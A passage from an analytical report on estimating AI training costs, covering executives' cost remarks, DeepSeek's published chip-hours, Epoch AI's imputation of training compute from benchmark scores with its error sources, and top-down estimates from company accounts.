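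If the final run cost exactly $40 million, the cost of development computing exceeds $100 million when the multiplier is above 2.5. Under the study's assumed distribution, the chance of that is a little over one in three.

### Amodei's billion-dollar models

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has given more figures than Altman. His statements from 2023 and 2024 include separate figures for finished models, models in training and future models, but people often quote him as saying simply that training a model costs a billion dollars.

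| Occasion | Finished models | Models in training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with the venture capital firm a16z, 2023 | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 | None given | About $1 billion in 2024, several billion and perhaps $10 billion in 2025 |
| Ezra Klein's podcast, April 2024 | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3 | Closer to $1 billion | $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
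| Norwegian wealth fund's podcast, June 2024 | About $100 million | "More like a billion" | $10 billion, then $100 billion |

The figures for finished models are the best supported, but Amodei was still summarizing what he knew of the industry. In the interview published by a16z, he began with "By all accounts" and added "I won't give exact numbers". A factor of two around $100 million gives a range of $50 million to $200 million, and a factor of three gives $33 million to $300 million. The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 falls outside the first range but inside the second, so we can't conclude much about that model's cost from his remarks.

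The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* quotes Amodei telling Klein that models in training were "closer in cost to $1 billion". He presumably meant closer to $1 billion than to $100 million, which leaves a wide range. The halfway point is $550 million arithmetically and about $320 million in orders of magnitude. He could know the budget for Anthropic's own next model, but he would have been relying on secondhand information about other developers' budgets. Budgets can also change before a run ends.

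Cottier and colleagues describe the same interview as a claim that developers would spend close to a billion dollars "on a single training run" in 2024, and say this implies an amortized cost. In the quoted passage, Amodei talks about what models cost to train, but he doesn't exclude experiments or mention a price basis. Readers of the paper can easily mistake these added details for something Amodei said.

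Amodei didn't say what his figure covered, which could explain most of the gap between it and the study's estimates. The study found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. From GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, that trend reaches about $200 million by January 2025, a fifth of what Amodei described. Doubling that to reflect rental prices gives $400 million, and multiplying by 2.2 to include development gives almost $900 million. He may have meant something else, but "close to a billion" could describe a model whose training run was in line with the trend.

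The forecasts concern intentions, and their dates moved. In 2023 Amodei thought models might cost up to $10 billion in 2025. By April 2024 he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. (He later put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model released in June 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars.)

News reports of the June 2024 podcast, listed on the fund's website as NBIM's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), differ in how they describe the lowest figure, $100 million. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* reports that many models cost that much at the time. Shibu (2024), in *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?*, describes it as the price "at the lower end of the spectrum", which makes it sound like a minimum for training any AI model, though companies were training useful small models for far less.

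In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave an example that is even easier to misuse. To explain the economics of AI companies, he supposed that a model cost $1 billion to train last year and then brought in $4 billion of revenue, with another $1 billion spent on running it. The model earns $2 billion, but the company still loses money because "we're spending $10 billion to train the next model". He had called these "stylized numbers" and explained, "I don't want to give information about Anthropic", but out of context the example looks like an admission about the company. Neither the $1 billion nor the $10 billion training figure belongs in a table of training costs. At most, the example suggests that he considers amounts of this size realistic for the industry.

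### DeepSeek's published figures

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published costs for two models in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), along with the chip-hours, the assumed price and what the costs left out. In both papers, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
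|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 total covers what *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls the official training. It leaves out earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose the architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out the cost of making the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning, since the 5,000 hours of post-training do not include that work.

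The chip-hours for V3's training itself look reasonable. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 2.66 million hours, that is about 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, or half that share of its peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formula and predicts about 2.5 million hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, because it assumes a price of little more than $1 an hour. The two calculations therefore differ by almost half on the cost, although they differ by only about a tenth on the amount of computing. The $2 price is also an assumption, since DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster.

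Many people compared V3's $5.6 million with everything American companies were spending. Amodei objected to this in a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He accepted that DeepSeek had spent "a few million on the model", but said it was wrong to compare this with the billions spent by US companies, and added, "They, like us, spent billions on all the R&D and effort". "They" probably means DeepSeek, since he went on to say that it had roughly as many chips. This is one of the most useful remarks by an executive from 2025, because he separated the cost of a run from a company's spending. But the billions are his own unsupported estimate and can't be used as the development cost of V3.

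*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, criticizes single dollar figures, giving DeepSeek-V3's as the example, and describes some of the work they omit. To choose a setting for one stage of fine-tuning, its developers ran four trials in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The trials used about 37,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $74,000. Another stage took days longer than planned because the cluster was unstable.

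The $294,000 figure for R1 caused more confusion. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3's base model further training, mainly reinforcement learning, and the figure covers only that training. Including the base model brings the total to about $5.9 million, 20 times as much, and that still excludes experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a smaller model.

DeepSeek added the $294,000 cost to the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The text of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly adds this to roughly $6 million for the base model, but the subheading describes the model as made "for $300,000". Heise's *Deepseek-R1* presented the number as "once again significantly lower than previous estimates", as if it replaced the V3 figure. By contrast, The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*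 warned that the sum excluded V3. It also cited outside estimates for V3 of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, which are so high that they must include much more than the training run.

Reuters, in the story carried by CTV News, compared the $294,000 with Altman's "much more" than $100 million, suggesting a gap of at least 340 times. But Altman was talking about training foundation models, the step that R1's figure leaves out. Including the base model reduces the gap to 17 times, and Altman's remark may also cover experiments and staff. Comparing compute is cleaner. The leaked total for GPT-4, 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, is about 6.5 times V3's. Reuters also reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, which comes to $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The rest of the $294,000 went mostly to R1-Zero.

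Even careful tables can lead to this kind of mistake. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists V3 at $5.576 million in the same column as MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, at $0.53 million. The label "RL stage" shows that M1's figure covers only reinforcement learning, but anyone who copies the figures without their labels will conclude that M1 cost a tenth as much as V3.

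### What to ask about a remark

A public remark about cost sometimes doesn't refer to a particular model. In August 2025, Altman talked about spending trillions of dollars on data centers (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*), but he was describing infrastructure for the whole company. Data centers serve customers and train many models over several years, so no share of the trillions can be assigned to a particular training run. Amodei's phrase "today's models" is also too vague to enter in a record for any one model.

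If the remark does concern a particular model, the next question is which costs it includes. Speakers seldom specify this, so an analyst should work out several readings, as with GPT-4 above, and keep all those that fit. Choosing the reading that matches an existing estimate and then citing the remark as confirmation of that estimate would be circular.

A public remark about cost may give a bound or an estimate. A lower bound such as "more than $100 million" can rule out smaller estimates once it is clear which costs it covers, but it gives no reason to prefer $110 million to $500 million. An analyst who has to store a single number should at least record "more than" beside it. The date of the remark also matters, because the figure for a finished run can be actual spending, while the figure for a run under way is partly a budget, and a forecast may describe a model that nobody ever trains.

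Finally, the speaker may benefit from making the cost sound high or low. Two months after the MIT event, Altman was asked in India about building a competitive model with $10 million. *‘Not possible to build AI with $10 mn’* (Mathew, 2025) quotes his answer: "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models." A high cost discourages rivals and helps to explain why a company needs so much money from investors. Anthropic also has to raise money, so the same caution applies to Amodei's forecasts. DeepSeek had the opposite incentive, since it was advertising its low costs. These incentives don't make the figures false, but a remark deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. Amodei had every reason to dispute the low cost of DeepSeek's training run, but he accepted that it had cost a few million dollars.

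## How is training compute inferred from benchmark scores?

For many closed models, nobody has leaked the number of chips or training tokens, and no executive has said anything useful about the cost. But test scores are nearly always available, because developers publish them to promote their models and outsiders can run the tests themselves. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an analyst can roughly estimate a model's training compute from its scores. This method, called benchmark imputation, is only the first step in calculating the cost.

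Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. MMLU covers general knowledge, GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5 has hard problems from high-school math competitions.

### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, outlines the method. The analyst first collects models with known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4, and their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, the analyst then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute. The curve starts out flat because weak models can only guess, rises once models can answer some of the questions, and flattens again as they approach a perfect score. The fit uses the logarithm because scores depend on ratios of compute. In the middle of the curve, going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP adds about as many points as going from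 10^25 to 10^26.

Epoch AI took the sigmoid from David Owen's 2024 study *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, which fitted sigmoids to the scores of publicly available models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, summarize Owen's finding by saying that performance is "moderately predictable" from compute. They add that predictions are especially hard when models have not yet reached the steep part of the curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that Owen pooled models from different families, although some families may get more out of the same compute than others. This pooling is a serious problem for imputing compute from scores.

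One common way to write the curve is:

Score = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log10 FLOP))

Here g is the score that guessing would get, b sets how steeply the curve rises, and a shifts it left or right. To run the curve backward, the analyst first removes the effect of guessing and then solves for the compute:

p = (score − g) ÷ (1 − g)

log10 FLOP = (ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − a) ÷ b

The quantity ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) is known as the log-odds. It is zero when p is one half.

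Epoch AI's own test results for GPQA Diamond are enough for a small example. Llama 3.1-70B, which Meta trained with about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 45%. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 51%. Each question has four options, so g is 25%. After the correction for guessing, the two scores are 0.267 and 0.347, with log-odds of −1.01 and −0.63. The curve that passes through both points has a = −14.804 and b = 0.554. GPT-4o scored 49%, which gives p = 0.32 and log-odds of −0.754:

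log10 FLOP = (−0.754 + 14.804) ÷ 0.554 ≈ 25.36

That is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56%, which on the same curve corresponds to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about five times as much.

The method needs far more than two models to fit a reliable curve, and more than one benchmark to give a reliable estimate. Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every benchmark on which the model has a score and takes the median. Its published estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are nearly the same, at 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably just unusually good at GPQA for its size, and taking the median limits the effect of one such result.

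The next step is to check the method on models whose compute is public. Epoch AI removes a model from the data, fits the curves without it, and compares the resulting estimate with the truth. Epoch AI published these results alongside its list of models that used more than 10^25 FLOP:

| Model left out | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
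| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (whole family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B (whole family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

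The compute estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.0. If everything else in a cost estimate is right, an error of that size would put the cost of a $50 million training run at either $23 million or $110 million.

This is respectable for a method that uses only test scores. But the table covers only six different models, all of which anyone can download, so the check can't detect an error that affects only closed models. Analysts need the method for closed models, whose developers may have better techniques than Meta or Alibaba and have published less about them.

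Finally, the analyst adjusts for the developer's known resources. A company with 5,000 H100 chips can perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, so a benchmark estimate of 10^26 would be hard to believe. Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with hardware details to estimate that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. It used similar reasoning for image generators, which have no standard benchmarks. Recraft V3 ranked near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025, but Epoch AI thought its developer was too small to have used 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives no formula for this adjustment, so it depends on the analyst's judgment.

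### Which models have imputed figures?

In January 2025, Epoch AI compared how fast training compute was growing for language models developed in China and elsewhere. Its database had no compute figures for several important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch imputed figures for 11 models. It kept these out of the main dataset because they were more speculative than most of the figures there. Including them did not noticeably change the results.

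Outside China, the compute of the largest language models was growing 4.8-fold a year, so an error of a factor of 2.2 moves a model only about six months along the trend. A few errors of that size have little effect on a trend line through 60 models, but an estimate of what GPT-4o cost to train would be off by the same factor of 2.2.

Epoch AI later included imputed figures in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP and labeled them "low-precision". The right-hand column below shows how much an average-sized error would change each figure.

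| Model | Imputed FLOP | With an error of 2.2 either way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 7.9 × 10^25 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 7.9 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^25 |
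| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |

The list exists because the EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for extra obligations. An ordinary error is enough to move Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro below that line. The figures also can't establish whether OpenAI spent more on GPT-4o than Anthropic spent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (For the latter, a remark by Amodei about its cost provides a rough check.)

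The compute figure imputed from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores looks too low. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated the model's cost from its hardware because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of FLOP. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The imputed figure is about half the low end of that range. OpenAI has confirmed neither estimate, but if the hardware evidence is even roughly right, a cost calculated from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores would be much too low.

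### How much does a difference of a few points matter?

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports that above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute. A difference of d points between two models therefore corresponds to a factor of 10^(d ÷ 12) in compute, which is 2.6 for five points and nearly 7 for ten.

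Scores on MATH Level 5 rise about 17 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a five-point error in the score changes the compute estimate by a factor of only 2.0. But Denain found the trend on MATH much noisier, meaning that models with the same compute have widely varying scores. An analyst needs a test on which scores rise steeply with compute and are similar for models with the same compute.

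Scores can easily differ by five points without any difference in training compute. In Epoch AI's results, GPT-4o scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points due to chance alone. On the two-model curve above, a score one standard error lower or higher would change the estimate from 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 or 4.4 × 10^25. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B have the same compute in Epoch AI's records, but the first scored 38% and the second 45%, which would imply a 3.8-fold difference in compute. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% in its February 2024 version to 58% in September. That gain would imply that Google used 12 times as much compute for the update, but it far more likely improved the fine-tuning.

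*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence of how loosely scores follow compute. It analyzes 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79 on average, enough to take a model from 50% to 69%. Among the larger models of major developers, whose training costs analysts most want to estimate, the effect was only 0.47, enough to take a model from 50% to 61%. The smaller effect makes compute harder to infer from scores, because a five-point difference near the middle of the scale corresponds to a 2.7-fold difference in compute for these models, compared with 1.8-fold on average.

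Mertens and colleagues then examined the differences between models that remained after accounting for compute, release period and developer. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On MATH Level 5, the factor was 186.

This spread becomes error when an analyst infers compute from a score. If the spread is symmetrical, an analyst who has only an MMLU-Pro score and knows how efficient the developer usually is will be off by a factor of up to 6.4 in either direction for four models out of five. Epoch AI's average error is much smaller, a factor of 2.2, presumably because Epoch AI used several benchmarks and a narrower set of models. I am wary of assuming that this average holds for a model unlike those six.

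### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, such as cleaner data and better network designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes each improvement as shifting the curve of score against compute to the left, so that a model reaches a given score with less compute. An analyst who uses last year's curve for this year's model will therefore overestimate its compute.

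GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 show how large the error can be. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, using an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the June 2023 version scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, was trained with a twentieth of the compute and scored 42%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, an analyst who started from GPT-4 would conclude that DeepSeek had used almost six times as much compute as OpenAI, which is more than a hundred times too high.

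To reduce the bias, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, meaning that they score at least as well as a curve through the Llama 3 models would predict for their compute. This excludes GPT-4 and other early models. Some bias remains, because Epoch AI thinks GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were probably more efficient than Llama 3. Even with the restriction, the estimate of DeepSeek-V2's training compute was 4.6 times too high.

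Correcting for the release date is less reliable because the rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that agree on a yearly gain of about three- to fourfold, but questions whether they measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, with a range from no gain to 50-fold.

That range makes a great difference to any one model. On the combined capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, scores 1.77. They estimate that capability rises by 0.168 each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so GPT-4o performs like a GPT-4 with 2.75 times the compute. How much compute it really took depends on how much of the improvement came from algorithms:

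| Assumed yearly gain from algorithms | Implied compute of GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50-fold | 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

The last figure is almost certainly too low, because Meta used more compute to train Llama 3-8B, a small model that scored far below GPT-4o. The first three are all believable, but they differ by a factor of eight.

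Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute at any given time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure is probably so high largely because it trained its small Phi models on synthetic data (text generated by other models). A curve fitted to ordinary small models would greatly overestimate the compute used to train a Phi model.

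Ruan and colleagues offer a more careful way to think about the result. They studied 77 open models from 21 families and found that, within a family, general capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Between families the lines differed. They therefore ask how much compute a model from a chosen family, such as Llama 2, would have needed to match the model in question:

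log(equivalent FLOP) = (capability − b) ÷ w

where b and w describe the line for the chosen family. They call the result equivalent FLOP and use it as a measure of capability. It requires no information about what the developer actually did, so they can calculate it for GPT-4 as easily as for an open model.

Benchmark imputation puts GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is the compute a developer using methods like those behind the reference models would have needed to reach GPT-4o's scores. It matches OpenAI's actual compute only if OpenAI was about as efficient as the reference models' developers. Adding more benchmarks improves the measurement of GPT-4o's capability but provides no information about OpenAI's efficiency.

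### Distillation and reasoning

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability with less compute, so estimates based on its scores overstate its training compute. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by September 2024 Flash scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, the same as GPT-4o.

Epoch AI's notes describe Flash as implicitly including the compute of 1.5 Pro. That is reasonable for studying how much compute it takes to reach a certain ability, but it would be misleading for estimating the price of a training run, because Google paid for the larger model once and also sold access to it. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving distilled models out of their main analysis of compute, but they admit that developers often don't disclose distillation. They suspect, for example, that OpenAI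 partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Synthetic data raises the same problem, and an analyst usually can't tell how much of it a developer used.

Reasoning models cause a larger error. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first of them, o1, released in September 2024, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the effect by running the sigmoid backward, from score to compute, as in imputation. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times as much training compute. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks the actual increase in training compute was probably below 20%.

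An analyst who inferred o1's training compute from its benchmark scores would overestimate it roughly tenfold. Part of the gain in scores comes from compute used when the model is run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking on, which raises the cost of each answer but not the cost of training.

Testing a model with its extended thinking turned off removes only part of the bias, because the effects of its reasoning training remain. Epoch AI attributes about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to this training. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about three.

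Compute could also be estimated from tests on which reasoning makes little difference. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. But Ho and colleagues found that Google's models do better on GeoBench than their general capability predicts, and several of Anthropic's Claude models do worse. An estimate from GeoBench alone would therefore overstate the compute used to train Google's models and understate it for those Claude models.

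The method fails most clearly for GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it did better on many tasks. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At their conversion rate, this gap would mean that OpenAI used 28 times as much compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5.

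Epoch AI also gives a rough illustration in dollars. A developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could, with reasoning techniques, get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Someone who priced the second model from its scores would get a figure nine times too high. (This concerns only the final run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computing on GPT-5 as a whole, because of the experiments.)

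### Contaminated and saturated tests

Test questions, or close copies of them, sometimes end up in a model's training data. This contamination raises the score without making the model more capable, so the imputed compute is too high. If instead the reference models were trained on the questions and the undisclosed model wasn't, the curve relating scores to compute is too high and the estimate is too low. New or private questions are the best protection, and using the median of many benchmarks helps if only a few have leaked.

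Developers can get a similar effect by reporting only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could affect its own capability index, and reduces the risk by running some tests itself and by taking scores from independent leaderboards, which also report results that are unfavorable to developers.

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. The curve is almost flat there, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates the loss of precision for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, using a simplified model of Epoch AI's index. A score of 50% determines a model's position on the index to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4 points.

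Saturation mostly makes estimates less certain, but faulty questions can also make them too low. If a tenth of a test's answer key is wrong, an excellent model will score only about 90%, and an analyst who takes 100% as the maximum will underestimate the model's ability. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 40% or more of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and Epoch AI rescales the scores to correct for this.

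Very low scores are no more useful. Mistral 7B got 14% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it didn't follow the answer format. The formula has no solution for such a score. An analyst should use only tests on which the model scores well above chance and well below the maximum.

Some training decisions also push estimates down. A developer may train a small model on far more data than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run for customers. Training then uses more compute than an analyst would infer from the model's scores. A large run can also go worse than planned and still cost the same. Most known biases make estimates too high, but an analyst can't treat an imputed figure as an upper limit.

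### Why imputed figures can't be used to study scores

Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude compute figures imputed from benchmark scores when they analyze how compute affects those scores. GPT-4o's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP came from the curve relating compute to scores, so GPT-4o will land close to that curve on any new chart of the two, however much compute OpenAI used. Adding more such models makes the relationship look stronger without adding evidence. Epoch AI's database records how it estimated each compute figure, so that researchers can filter out the imputed ones.

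The method also can't show whether OpenAI was more efficient than the developers of the reference models, because it assumes they were about equally efficient. Epoch AI's comparison of China with other countries was safer because it tracked compute over time rather than scores. Even there, improving algorithms would inflate the compute estimates for newer models and make growth look faster than it was. This is less of a concern because the results hardly changed when Epoch AI added the 11 models.

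Unverified compute figures can also distort comparisons of model efficiency. Mertens and colleagues took compute figures for large closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. For GPT-4.5 they used 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 62 times Epoch AI's imputed figure and seven times the top of the range from Epoch's hardware estimate. They found GPT-4.5 unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model. Its model-specific efficiency was 1.3 log-odds lower than Llama 2 70B's, which at their average slope equals a factor of about 45 in compute. If the compute figure for GPT-4.5 was 45 times too high, that error would explain the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues call the LifeArchitect.ai figures highly uncertain, and their broad conclusions held when they excluded the 16 models that relied on them.

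### Does the method still work for recent models?

Epoch AI had largely stopped inferring compute from benchmark scores by mid-2025. GPT-4.5, released that February, is the last model with an imputed figure on its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI declined to impute figures for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they are reasoning models, and recorded only that each probably exceeded the threshold. It also declined to impute one for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model was newer than the others and better algorithms would make its compute look too high. Epoch AI did not apply this rule consistently, since it imputed a figure for GPT-4.5, which came out a few weeks later. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it relied on Anthropic's comments about the cost, and for Claude Opus 4 it guessed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP by comparing the model with others.

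The method seems to have produced no public estimates for 2026, although the closed 2026 releases that Costa found without compute figures all have plenty of benchmark scores. Nearly all leading models now use reasoning, and hardly any of them have known compute, so an analyst would have few suitable models for fitting a curve.

Combined capability scales have taken over part of the job. Ho and colleagues built theirs from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

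Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the calculation can place models on one scale even if they have no test in common. For example, it can compare a 2023 model with a 2025 model that would get full marks on every test the older one took.

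The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to current data. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the index makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute. The index can therefore rank models whose developers disclose nothing. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, a score of 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. It gives Claude Fable 5, released in June, a score of 162.5.

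An analyst could impute compute from such a scale instead of using a separate curve for each benchmark. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tests a similar two-step method in the forward direction, predicting a combined capability measure from compute and then a benchmark score from that measure. The combined measure reduces the noise from individual tests and largely avoids saturation. The main problem remains, because converting points into FLOP still requires knowing how efficient the developer was, and the GPT-5 estimate that was off by a factor of 28 used a combined scale.

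A newer approach looks for signs of a model's size instead of its ability. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) calculates a minimum number of parameters from how much well-known text a model has memorized. It reports valid minimums for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models in its test, and gives minimums for 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Reasoning training should distort this measure less than it distorts test scores. Getting from a minimum size to a cost still takes several steps, since the analyst would also need the numbers of active parameters and training tokens.

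## What do investor documents and company accounts show about a single training run?

Leaked hardware details and benchmark scores help an analyst estimate the amount of computing, which the analyst then has to price. Pitch decks, leaked projections and, since 2026, share-offering prospectuses have shown what several AI companies spend on computing in dollars. But that spending covers everything a company did with its chips over a quarter or a year, and the analyst has to work out how much of it went to one run.

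### Working down from the total

The top-down method starts with a company's whole computing bill and removes whatever wasn't a final training run:

Final training runs = total computing − serving users − experiments and other research

The analyst first subtracts the cost of inference, the computing that models use to answer users. Some companies disclose this cost, and for others the analyst can estimate it from revenue and profit margin. The analyst then subtracts the cost of trial runs, failed runs, basic research and unreleased models. Companies almost never disclose these costs, so the analyst has to assume a ratio of research computing to final runs. The remainder covers all the models the company trained in the period, so the analyst also has to decide how much of it to assign to the model in question.

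An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still use the total as an upper bound, since a single run can't cost more than all the computing the company paid for during that time. This still requires care, because a run that starts in November and ends in February falls into two years' accounts. A company may also spread a cost over several years (amortization), so its reported expense for the first year is lower than what it spent.

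If a company rents its chips, its accounts show what it paid cloud providers, which corresponds to rental-price cost. If it owns them, the accounts show depreciation, which is closer to amortized cost.

### Did GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars?

According to a leaked projection, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other operating costs. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August of that year. Computing, data and staff add up to about $506 million, but that is projected spending for the whole company, so it can't be taken as the cost of GPT-4.

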